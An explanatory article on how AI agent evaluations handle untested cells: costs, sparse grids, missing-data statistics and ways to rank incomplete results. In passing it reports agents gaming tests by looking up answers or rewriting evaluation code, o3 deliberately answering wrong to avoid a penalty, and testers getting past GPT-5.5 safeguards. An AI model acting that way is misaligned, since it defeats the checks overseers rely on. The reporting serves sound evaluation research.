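# Untested Cells in AI Agent Evaluations: Marking Them Unproven or Estimating Them from Representative Tasks

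## The evaluation grid and why most of it is empty

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act over many steps. To fix a bug, it opens a file, runs a command, reads the output, edits the code and runs the command again, until it finishes or runs out of budget. Agents now write software, search the web and handle customer requests, and the people who build, buy or regulate them want to know what a particular agent can do. The standard method is an evaluation, which gives the agent a set of tasks with checkable results and counts the successes.

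Each attempt at a task costs money, so most pairings of agent and task have never been tested. How an evaluator treats these gaps in the published results affects what a reader may conclude about an agent.

### Agents, configurations and tasks

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, turns that text into actions. It supplies the tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps, retries after errors and applies a stopping rule. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, note that the literature uses "scaffold", "harness" and "agent" for the same thing.

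Since the scaffold affects the result, a score applies to a configuration, meaning one exact combination of model, scaffold, reasoning effort (a setting for how much text the model works through before it acts), tools and budget. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium effort is one configuration inside SeeAct, a scaffold that operates websites from screenshots, and another inside Browser-Use, a different web scaffold.

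A task is one job with a rule for deciding success. In SWE-bench Verified, the agent gets a bug report and the full code of a real software project, and it succeeds if its patch makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others. In TAU-bench Airline, a second language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to cancel two bookings, and the agent must handle the request while following the airline's policy document. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks scored the same way. The success rate is the share of tasks, or of attempts at one task, that a configuration completes.

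All of this fits naturally into a grid. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, writes it as a matrix X with one row per agent and one column per task. The entry Xᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i solved task j and 0 if it failed. Where the agent made several attempts, the entry is the fraction that succeeded: on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, each agent tries each task five times. The agent's benchmark score is then the plain average along its row:

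yᵢ = (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ) / m

where m is the number of tasks. The formula presupposes a complete row. Within a single benchmark that is often a fair assumption, because an evaluator who has set up the benchmark usually runs the whole task list.

The grid can also have one column per benchmark, with a single success rate for each configuration. At either scale, a cell is one configuration on one task or benchmark, and it is untested if no valid run exists for it. Most untested cells are in the benchmark-level grid, where the rows are every combination of model, scaffold and effort that someone might want to use.

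### What it costs to fill a row

The best public accounts of cost come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which a team led from Princeton University built to run many agents on many benchmarks under common conditions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The team surveyed 30 agent benchmarks and picked nine, covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They ran nine models, some at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of twelve settings. For most benchmarks they used an existing scaffold written for that benchmark, and on three of them they also tried their own general-purpose scaffold. Shared software ran the attempts in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines and logged the price of every model call.

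The result was 21,730 rollouts (a rollout is one attempt by one configuration at one task) at a cost of about $40,000. Ndzomga points out that this money bought at most two scaffolds per benchmark and only one run of each combination of scaffold and model. Kapoor and colleagues say they ran most evaluations only once because of the cost, so they had no confidence intervals. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that eight runs per cell would raise the cost to roughly $320,000.

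Ndzomga puts the median cost of running one agent through HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800 in API fees. (Ndzomga writes of eight benchmarks but itemises seven, whose medians sum to $790.) Costs vary widely. On HAL's version of SWE-bench Verified, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high effort. The most expensive run of a whole benchmark cost $2,829, on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that combine web search with reasoning.

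Part of that spread comes from token prices. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens when Kapoor and colleagues ran it, and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. Cost also depends on the benchmark. An average run of ScienceAgentBench, which consists of data-analysis tasks, cost $13, while an average run of Online Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on websites, cost more than $450. The scaffold also affects cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 inside SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 inside Browser-Use cost $1,577 and had a success rate two points lower.

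Some benchmarks are more expensive to run than HAL's. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on stopping agent runs early, puts the cost of one pass over SWE-bench Multimodal at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per agent, including grading, according to Hugging Face.

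Falling model prices have not eased the problem so far. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance is falling, but the overall cost of benchmarking is rising because evaluators want results for the better models, which are larger and produce much longer reasoning. By 2025, some runs of SWE-bench Verified already cost thousands of dollars.

### How much of the grid has a score

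Before HAL, the grid for its chosen models and benchmarks was incomplete. Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results and found none for their twelve settings on AssistantBench, a set of web-assistance tasks. Only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the models using the same scaffold, so the existing scores were hard to compare.

HAL filled many of those cells, but not all. Kapoor and colleagues made 186 runs and report 142 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark in their main analysis. The other 44 belong to comparisons they did not complete; for instance, they ran the general-purpose scaffold on GAIA with only some models. They never ran Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, half as much as the entire leaderboard. Hugging Face nevertheless describes the $40,000 as covering "all 81 cells" of nine models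 by nine benchmarks.

The leaderboard has since grown, but its coverage has not kept up. Hardy and colleagues count 54 models (treating the same model at two effort levels as two), 13 scaffolds and 29,923 rollouts. Eleven of the 13 scaffolds have results on only one benchmark. Of the 486 possible pairs of model and benchmark, 182 (37%) have a score with at least one scaffold. That percentage overstates coverage because it ignores which scaffold produced the score. The 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks occur in 21 pairings, which makes 1,134 possible cells for the 54 models, and 287 of those (25%) have results.

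Ndzomga's totals for HAL are about $46,000 and 242 runs, or about $190 a run. At that rate, filling the other 847 cells once each would cost about $160,000, assuming that the missing runs cost the same as the ones people chose to make.

HAL is a deliberate attempt to fill a grid, and the public record as a whole is much emptier. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published scores in May 2026 from release announcements, technical reports and leaderboards, following every mention of a new model until they found no more. The resulting grid covers 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with scores in 7.6% of the cells.

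They then filtered the matrix, merging near-duplicate models and benchmarks and keeping only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The fill rate rose to 23.3% without any new test runs, because the filtering removed sparse rows and columns, along with more than 1,800 scores. Stricter thresholds give denser grids, but none of the thresholds they tabulate produces a grid that is 50% full.

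| Grid | Possible cells | Cells with a score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scores, May 2026, before filtering | 59,408 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| Public scores, May 2026, after filtering | 11,172 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| HAL, models by benchmarks | 486 | 182 | 37% |
| HAL, models by scaffold-and-benchmark pairings | 1,134 | 287 | 25% |

The two public-score rows cover mathematics and general-knowledge tests as well as agent benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos keep only one setting per model, so a grid with a separate row for every scaffold and effort level would be even emptier. Popular models on popular benchmarks also account for a disproportionate share of the filled cells.

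### Gaps with other causes

Money explains a good deal of this, but a larger budget would leave some cells empty.

Some configurations cannot run some tasks. A scaffold that works from screenshots needs a model that accepts images. Software changes can also make a configuration fail without warning. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, it dropped a setting that many scaffolds relied on, and those scaffolds failed until their developers rewrote them. Whole columns can be missing too. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to include a cybersecurity benchmark in HAL but left it out because it was too difficult to integrate.

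Other cells have been run, but without a valid result. HAL's team spent about $1,000 testing models on TAU-bench Airline with the benchmark's official few-shot scaffold, which shows the model worked examples first. The team later discovered that the examples came from the test itself and discarded the results. By the definition above, those cells are untested again.

Cells also stay empty because models are withdrawn. A benchmark published this year can't be run on a model that its developer withdrew last year unless the weights are public. Scores listed under one name may also come from different models. When a newer version of DeepSeek R1 came out, the hosting company Together AI switched its service to that version the same day and kept the name, so runs from before and after the switch test different models. In the public matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that newer models often have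 scores on different benchmarks from older ones, which leaves blocks of empty cells between the generations.

Gaps can also appear when an evaluator stops adding models. According to a notice on Princeton University's *HAL* site, the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so models released during the pause have no row there.

Some results exist but are never published. Roughly four in five scores in the filtered public matrix come from model developers' own materials, so developers largely choose which cells the public sees. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that the scores in a release announcement are a small fraction of the evaluations run during development. Many of the unpublished evaluations are of intermediate versions that no one outside the developer will use. It is hard to know how often developers withhold unflattering scores for finished models,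 because outsiders can't distinguish a withheld result from an evaluation that was never run.

Finally, a filled cell in the wide grid can still have gaps in the grid of individual tasks. HAL's score for SWE-bench Verified, for example, comes from a reduced version with 50 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, which leaves nine-tenths of the row in the task grid blank.

### A small example

An invented grid illustrates the choice. Agents A and B are two fixed configurations, the columns are three benchmarks, and the scores are success rates in percent.

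| | Coding | Data work | Browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 80 | 70 | untested |
| Agent B | 75 | 65 | 40 |

A is five points ahead of B on both benchmarks they share. Someone who needs an agent for browsing has a measured score for B but none for A. Any overall average for A depends on how the evaluator treats the empty cell.

An evaluator can mark the cell unproven, leaving out the number and stating that the evidence does not establish how well A browses. The alternative is to estimate A's browsing score from its scores on coding and data work and B's scores on all three, and to report the result as an estimate.

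## What a test result proves about what an agent can do

In the hypothetical grid, agent A has an 80% success rate on coding and no result for browsing. What to put in the empty cell depends partly on what the coding result establishes about A. Readers draw at least five different claims from results like this, and the 80% supports some of them better than others.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
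| The agent did this task once | One valid run, with a log that rules out shortcuts |
| The agent does this task at a given rate | Repeated, independent attempts at the task |
| The agent succeeds at a given rate across a target domain | Runs on tasks that represent the domain |
| The agent is better than another agent | Both agents on the same tasks with the same scoring, and a gap too large for chance |
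| The agent cannot do this task | Many failures, in a set-up good enough that a better one would not have changed the result |

"The agent" in each row means one configuration.

An agent's success rate across many tasks doesn't show how reliably it solves any one of them. Suppose agent A attempts 100 coding tasks once each and solves 80. It may solve those 80 every time and the other 20 never, or it may solve each of the 100 four times out of five. Retrying a failed task would usually work in the second case but never in the first. To find out which is true, evaluators have to run A on the same tasks repeatedly.

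A's lead over B on coding, 80 to 75, could also easily be chance. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error of the difference is about six points if the two sets of results are independent, which is more than the five-point gap. Giving both agents the same tasks usually reduces the error, because hard tasks then lower both scores.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

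The claim that an agent cannot do something is the hardest of the five to support. The argument runs as follows:

1. A configuration can do a task, in the weakest sense of "can", if its success rate on the task is above zero.
2. A configuration with a success rate of zero never produces a valid success.
3. So one valid success proves that the configuration can do the task.
4. A configuration with a success rate between zero and 100% fails some of the time.
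5. So one failure does not prove that the configuration cannot do the task, and a string of failures only makes a high success rate unlikely.
6. The same model might succeed in a different configuration.
7. So failures support the claim that a model cannot do the task only if there were many of them and elicitation was adequate. (Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes, through prompts, tools and budget, to bring out the best performance.)

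A success is valid if the agent really did the task and the check tests what is being claimed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read hundreds of agent logs and compared what they found with reports from several evaluation organisations. They cite a finding that project maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench patches that pass the tests. A pass there proves only that the agent can make the tests pass, not that it can write a patch people would accept.

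Failures have a wider range of causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable output, ambiguous wording and answer-parsing problems, and calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half the failed tasks. Models also refuse tasks, and graders record the refusals as failures. Occasionally a model fails on purpose. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that doing too well in physics would bring a penalty, so it should answer wrongly.

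A test result can also be wrong because the task is flawed. Kirgis and colleagues found errors and ambiguities in TAU-bench Airline's tasks when they reviewed logs from the benchmark. They estimate that these defects led the benchmark to understate by nearly 50% how often frontier agents solve a task in all five of five attempts.

### Cheating, luck and timeouts

Some successes come from shortcuts. Agents have found the answers to capture-the-flag exercises (security puzzles with a hidden string to retrieve) in online blogs, read the future state of a project from its version history, and rewritten evaluation code so that it reported success. These runs prove that the agent can look up an answer or tamper with a grader, but they are not evidence of whether it can do the task as its designers intended. If the agent has no other run on that task, the cell is still untested.

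Counting cheating runs as successes can greatly raise a headline figure. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's first-pass estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours, and it fell to about 6 hours once reviewers stopped crediting those runs. If the cheating runs count as failures, the lower figure may understate what the model can do, because an agent that took a shortcut might have completed the task honestly had the shortcut not been there.

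An agent can also succeed by luck. Random guessing gets a four-option question right a quarter of the time, but it won't repair a large codebase. If an agent succeeds once in 100 attempts at a task whose answer is hard to guess, that success proves it can do the task in the weak sense. The estimated success rate is 1%, with a 95% upper bound of 4.7%.

Whether a 1% success rate is useful depends on the application. If each attempt costs $2 and checking the answer costs almost nothing, a solve costs $200 on average, which an attacker might be willing to pay. A customer-service agent that gets one chance with each customer is useless at 1%. For similar reasons, OpenAI suggests that reports consider the expected cost per successful solve alongside the success rate.

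Some researchers build a threshold into the definition instead. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reserves the word "capability" for tasks on which the model's probability of success is above a set minimum, to exclude lucky guesses. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), a team mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), use a simpler rule in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They count a task as "unlocked" if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, and they give each model five runs under each test condition.

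With five runs, that rule rarely passes an agent by fluke. An agent with a 1% success rate would pass about once in 1,000 five-run tests. But the rule also fails many unreliable agents. One that succeeds half the time would fail 19% of these tests, and one that succeeds a tenth of the time would fail 92%.

A timeout is a failure of the configuration, because the budget is part of the configuration. It is weak evidence about the same model with more time or tokens, so it helps to know why each run stopped. In one arm of their experiment, McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers and told them each time whether they were right. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, 39% of the unsuccessful runs ended because the tokens ran out. On SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repair tasks, the share was about 1%, and the rest ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer. Repeating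 an answer is better evidence of inability than running out of tokens, although a different scaffold might still have led the model to try something new.

### The arithmetic of zero successes

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and never succeeds. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

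p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts, 0.05^(1/10) is 0.741, so the bound is 26%.

| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

An agent with a success rate above 26% would fail ten times in a row less than 5% of the time. The probability that the agent's rate is below 26% also depends on what the evaluator believed beforehand, so it need not be 95%. If an agent fails all n attempts, and n is more than about 30, the corresponding upper bound on its success rate is about 3/n.

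The top row describes most of HAL's task grid, since the team usually ran each configuration once. A single failure rules out very few possible success rates on that task, even though the average over a whole benchmark may be fairly precise. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 attempts, which would cost about $550 for one configuration on one task at HAL's average of about $1.84 per attempt. At the $32 per task that Claude Opus 4.1 cost on SWE-bench Verified, they would cost more than $9,500.

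All of this assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. In practice, failures often share a cause, such as a missing file, a broken tool or a model setting that the scaffold can't handle. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a fault ruins the whole batch. Then the chance that every attempt fails is at least 10%, however able the agent is, and more attempts can't bring it below 5%. Reading a few logs to check for such a fault would help more than running another fifty attempts.

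Repeated submissions within one run aren't independent, because the agent's earlier mistakes affect its later submissions. If an evaluator draws ten different tasks at random from a domain and the agent fails them all, the result bounds the agent's average success rate across the domain, but not its success rate on any one of those tasks.

### Failures that a larger budget would fix

Even a tight bound on the success rate applies only to the configuration tested. Fifty failures with a budget of one million tokens don't show what the model would do with fifty million.

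McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the token budget affects scores. They ran six models on five benchmarks with one scaffold and budgets well above the usual ones, and added existing AISI data from two cybersecurity tests. On FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although the test used only twelve problems and the gain varied a lot between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. But on SWE-Bench Pro, where evaluators already allow about 16 million tokens, nearly doubling the budget added only 0.3 points.

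Some of the clearest cases of too small a token budget came from cybersecurity. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving near the cap of 50 million tokens, gaining at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Kirgis and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Folkerts and others, describe the rise in cyber performance as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same amount. The gains have to slow before performance reaches 100%, but we can't tell from the log-linear trend where that will happen.

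A curve that flattens is easier to interpret, though still not conclusive. In The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, the scores of the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off before the cap of 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues think the older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had reached the limit of what it could do, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off because it was already completing most of the steps. They also found that newer models usually reach higher scores at large budgets, where they solve harder tasks. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore be too small to show what this year's can do. Their figures are also lower bounds, because they tried only one fairly simple scaffold.

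### OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators

In May 2026, OpenAI published advice on these problems for third parties that test its own and other models. If a score is still rising with the budget, OpenAI recommends reporting it as performance under that scaffold and budget, and as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI also sorts the claims that evaluations test into three kinds, each with its own requirements.

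To claim capability under strong elicitation is to claim that a system can complete tasks of a certain type when the set-up brings out its best performance. Evaluators should use the strongest credible scaffold, tools and budget, and report these along with the cost and why they consider the set-up fair.

A claim of safeguard robustness is in effect a claim of inability, because it means that a certain kind of attacker cannot get past a system's protections. It therefore needs evidence that meets the same standard as other claims of inability. OpenAI wants evaluators to use the strongest credible attack within a defined budget. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a custom scaffold for the attack. They found a single method that got past the safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, whereas testers who tried only simple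 prompts might have concluded that the safeguards held.

The remaining kind is a controlled comparison, the claim that one system outperforms another under a shared set-up. OpenAI advises fixing the tasks, scoring and budget, and using either one scaffold or a standard set chosen in advance. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that identical conditions can be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. They would compare each model under the conditions in which it does best. OpenAI also allows this if the report labels it as a comparison of whole systems or of performance under strong elicitation. A company that will run every model in one scaffold needs the shared set-up. Someone asking which of two models is more dangerous should compare them at their best.

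OpenAI advises the people who evaluate its own models to run at least a baseline through Codex, which will tend to raise the models' scores. But higher scores on dangerous tasks also make a model look more dangerous, so the advice is not obviously self-serving.

### What it means to have a capability

So far, "can" has mostly meant a success rate above zero. Harding and Sharadin think this is too weak. They imagine a program that ignores its input and picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working patch for any bug, but no one would say it can fix bugs.

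They want an account of capability that counts reliable success but not coincidental success. A model told to answer "57" to everything will get 23 + 34 right without doing any addition. They also want the account to allow that a model can have an ability but perform badly because of a poor prompt, much as an expert on vases may misjudge one in bad light.

Their proposal adapts an old idea in philosophy, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. A model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, it reliably succeeds at X when its output is best explained as directed at doing X. "Directed at" replaces "trying" and does not require the model to have intentions. One way to test for it is to alter the input. Changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but changing "+" to "plus" should not. The model that was told to say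 "57" fails the first check because its answer stays the same.

An evaluator who follows this account discards outputs that were not attempts at the task, such as refusals and memorised answers that stop being right when the problem changes, and measures the success rate among the rest. They repeat this under several sets of conditions and credit the model with the ability if it succeeds reliably under any of them. Harding and Sharadin warn that the result is less trustworthy if the model tried on only a narrow range of cases. They developed the test for language models and leave open what it should be for larger systems built around them. For an agent that takes thousands of steps, altering the task and running it again would be expensive, so evaluators would probably have to rely more on logs.

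If having an ability means succeeding reliably, one success no longer proves much, because successes and failures are both data for estimating a success rate. There is still an asymmetry across test conditions, though. Finding one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds shows that it has the ability, but failing to find such a set after trying several doesn't show that none exists.

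Harding and Sharadin discuss an objection about safety training. Suppose developers trained a model so thoroughly that it never tried to write hate speech, whatever the prompt. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, so it seems to have the ability under the definition. But most people would say the training had removed that ability.

They first reply that it is unclear whether "it would succeed if it tried" is definitely true or false of such a model. If it is true, they can add a condition from work on human abilities, that the model must have an action practically available to it that would lead to X if it tried that action. For a language model, they measure availability by the probability that it produces text that counts as the action. If no text would count, the action is unavailable.

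That deals with the imagined case, but it makes availability a matter of degree, so an evaluator has to distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one. If an agent refuses in all of a hundred attempts, the upper bound on the probability is 3%, and only for prompts like the ones tested. Attackers search for prompts that work, so their attempts are not the independent draws the formula assumes.

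## What an untested cell means and how to mark it

Each upper bound above depends on the number of attempts. In the invented grid, agent A has made no attempts at browsing, so its success rate there could be anything from zero to 100%. A leaderboard would probably show a dash in that cell. Leaderboards also use dashes for several other reasons, and a reader who can't tell which one applies may draw the wrong conclusion about A.

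### Six states behind a blank

| State | What happened | What to print |
|---|---|---|
| Never run | Nobody has tried this configuration on this task or benchmark | "Untested", with the reason, such as cost |
| Run but invalid | Every run had a fault, such as a leaked answer or a broken grader | "Untested: runs discarded", with the fault |
| Impossible to run | The configuration lacks something the task requires | "Not applicable", with the missing requirement |
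| Tested but unreported | Someone has a valid result and hasn't published it | "No published result" |
| Inconclusive | There are valid runs, but too few to settle the claim | The score, the number of attempts and an interval, with the claim marked "unproven" |
| Failed | There are valid runs and no successes | 0%, with the number of attempts |

The first three rows of the table each describe a kind of untested cell. Outsiders usually can't tell an unreported result from a test that nobody ran, so "no published result" is often the most they can say in either case.

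Merging these states can make an agent look worse or better than it is. If HAL's team had counted Claude Opus 4.1's skipped run on Online Mind2Web as a failure, they would have penalised the model for its price. Conversely, suppose A's developer tested it on browsing, got 30% and left the score out of the announcement. A customer who assumes the test was never run won't suspect a low score.

Evaluations often count invalid runs as failures. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers five benchmarks with public task-level scores, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Removing the tasks flagged as faulty raised the average score on all five, which suggests that faulty tasks caused some of the recorded failures. Removing only the tasks with major faults still changed scores enough to matter for rankings.

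A model that reads only text can't work in SeeAct, which relies on screenshots. Readers would take a zero in that cell as a sign that the model is bad at browsing, though it might do well in a scaffold that supplies the page as text. Marking the cell "never run" would also be wrong, because the combination can't be run at any budget.

Inconclusive results are common even where every cell has a score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) checks how reliable a leaderboard's ranking is with the bootstrap, which redraws the tasks at random many times and ranks the models again on each draw. On SWE-bench Verified, the 80% interval for each of the two leading models runs from first place to sixth, and 13 models share the top tier. The claim that any one model is the best is therefore unproven. If a table listed that claim as "untested", someone might pay to rerun the same benchmark, when they would need more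 tasks to tell the models apart.

A dash can also hide a real failure. If A scored 0% on browsing but the table showed a dash, a reader who averaged the visible scores would get 75% for A instead of 50%.

*HandWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict how scenes involving hands will unfold, keeps these states apart in its data files. When it exports a missing score as zero, it stores the original status and the reason beside the zero. It leaves out metrics that can't apply, using the same rule for every model, and gives no overall score while a required result is unresolved.

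### Three classes of missing data

The reason a cell is empty also affects what we can infer about it from the filled cells. Statisticians sort missing data into three classes by cause. The names of these classes are easy to confuse, and *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?* (Bhaskaran and Smeeth, 2014) explains them with examples from medical records.

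Data are "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with any of the values. If blood-pressure readings are missing in this way, the patients without one are a random subset of all patients. The same would be true of an evaluation grid if the evaluator could test only half the cells and chose them at random. The average of the scored cells would then be a fair estimate of the average of the whole grid.

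Data are "missing at random" if other recorded facts explain any difference between the missing values and the observed ones. For example, doctors measure blood pressure more often in older patients, who also tend to have higher blood pressure, so the missing readings would be lower on average. But if patients of the same age and health have similar readings whether or not a doctor recorded them, an analyst can estimate the missing readings from those of similar patients. Claude Opus 4.1's cell may be missing at random, because it is empty due to cost, which depends largely on published prices. However, the correction requires scores from comparable models, and an evaluator who skips every expensive model won't have any.

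Data are "missing not at random" if the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself, even among cases with otherwise identical records. Bhaskaran and Smeeth's example is body mass index. Doctors are more likely to record it for patients who are visibly overweight, so among patients whose records are otherwise identical, those without a recorded BMI tend to be lighter.

Selective reporting by developers belongs to this last class, because a developer who looks at a score before deciding whether to publish it makes the gap depend on the score. If two models have the same price, release date and published results, the one that did worse on a further benchmark is more likely to have a blank there, and nothing in the public record shows the difference. *GardenBench* (2026) describes it as a well-documented concern that providers can publish the benchmarks on which their models do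 well and withhold weaker results. Even a cell that nobody has run can carry this bias, because a developer may skip benchmarks that its internal results suggest would go badly.

The best-documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests and found that the site let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the scores they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Few people would ever use most of those versions, so their missing scores hardly matter in themselves. The trouble is what hiding them does to the score that does appear. If 27 versions were equally good and their ratings had independent, normally distributed errors, the best rating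 would be about two standard errors too high on average. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they disclose.)

Sometimes researchers know exactly how a value's size caused it to be missing. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses the probabilities that commercial models assign to possible answers, but the models' providers return probabilities for only the 19 most likely first tokens. In a yes-or-no test, an answer drops off that list when the model is almost certain of the other one, so a missing probability must be very low. Leaving out these cases removes the ones where the model is most confident. Outsiders don't know how developers decide which scores to leave unpublished, so they can't draw this kind of conclusion from a missing score.

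They also cannot find the rule by studying the published scores. Bhaskaran and Smeeth stress that the data alone cannot show whether data are missing at random, because the answer depends on the missing values. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) illustrates the difficulty by applying a standard correction from economics, which models the score and the decision to report it together, to an archive of published machine-learning results. The correction works reliably only if something affects whether a result appears without affecting the result itself, such as a conference page limit. The archive recorded nothing of the kind, and 8 of the 13 fits gave an implausible perfect correlation between the score and the decision to report it. Among the other fits, one pair of image benchmarks gave a correlation of 0.87, as if researchers published their better results, while machine translation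 gave −0.90, as if they published their worse ones. The paper presents these numbers as a warning rather than an estimate.

Even gaps unrelated to the scores can make estimates of a model's ability less accurate. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) took a nearly complete grid of results on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, blanked out cells following the pattern of gaps in real published scores, and estimated each model's general ability from the rest. The rank correlation between those estimates and held-out scores fell from 0.23 to 0.08. Because the pattern came from other models, this drop doesn't include any bias from developers hiding low scores.

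### Four ways to average the invented grid

Agent A scored 80 on coding and 70 on data work but was not tested on browsing. Agent B scored 75 on coding, 65 on data work and 40 on browsing. Which agent ranks higher depends on how the evaluator treats A's empty browsing cell.

| Treatment of the blank | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the reported cells | 75 | 60 | A leads by 15 |
| Average only the shared benchmarks | 75 | 70 | A leads by 5 |
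| Count the blank as zero | 50 | 60 | B leads by 10 |
| Allow any score from 0 to 100 | 50 to 83.3 | 60 | Undetermined |

Medical researchers face the same choice when patients drop out of a clinical trial. *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Higgins, White and Wood, 2008) reviews the options, which include a close counterpart to each row of the table.

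Averaging only the reported cells corresponds to analysing only the patients whose outcomes are known. Higgins and colleagues think this is probably the most common practice when researchers combine trials. In the grid, it puts A 15 points ahead of B, and ten of those points come from B's low score on browsing. If B's developer had skipped that test, B's average would be 70.

Averaging only the benchmarks both agents ran removes that distortion, but it discards B's browsing score and supports only the narrow claim that A did slightly better on coding and data work. With more agents, the set of benchmarks they all share shrinks quickly, and in a sparse grid it may be empty. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* that discarding incomplete data or ignoring certain tasks can bias a ranking.

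The choice between these two averages matters less when there are few gaps. *SlopBench* (2026), which measures repetitive AI writing in eighteen models, is missing 232 outputs (1.15%). Its published scores average whatever is available. Rescoring on only the scenarios that all eighteen models completed left the top and bottom of the ranking unchanged and moved seven models in the middle, all within their published margins of error. But the gaps were concentrated. GPT-5.6 Luna was missing 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, so its score in that category is less comparable with the others than a reader would expect from the overall 1.15%.

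Counting blanks as zero makes sense when a missing result indicates failure. Trials of treatments to stop smoking commonly assume that everyone who drops out is still smoking. Similarly, an agent that crashes before submitting an answer has failed the task. HandWorldBench gives a zero when a model produces no usable result on a case that applies to it. But Agent A's result is missing because nobody ran it, so the zero puts B ahead based on a test that A never took.

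The final treatment is to calculate the best and worst cases. If A's browsing score is x, its average is (150 + x)/3, which ranges from 50 to 83.3 and exceeds B's 60 whenever x is above 30. A buyer who is confident that A would complete at least a third of browsing tasks can therefore choose A on the overall average without knowing x. The range holds for every class of missing data because it doesn't depend on why the cell is empty.

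The drawback is that the ranges widen quickly. If scores run from 0 to 100, a range's width in points equals the percentage of the row that is blank. In HAL's grid of models by benchmarks, 63% of the cells are empty, so the ranges would average 63 points and few models could be ranked.

Ranking by benchmarks won can give a firmer answer than ranking by average score. A beat B on coding and data work, so A wins at least two of the three benchmarks whatever happens on browsing. Himmi and colleagues use this idea in a ranking method that lists every order of the systems consistent with the observed results and counts how often each system comes out ahead. Here A could finish above or below B on browsing, so the method gives each agent half a win there, and A leads by 2.5 to 0.5. This assumes the two orders are equally likely.

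Higgins and colleagues also suggest handling each gap according to its recorded reason. In trials of haloperidol, a drug for schizophrenia, they counted patients who left because the treatment wasn't working as failures. They assumed that patients lost for administrative reasons improved at the same rate as the patients in the same group who stayed. An evaluator could likewise give a zero to an agent that crashed and leave out a benchmark the agent couldn't run. Readers can make these choices themselves only if the evaluator publishes the reason for each blank.

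### Evaluation Cards: a database that leaves blanks alone

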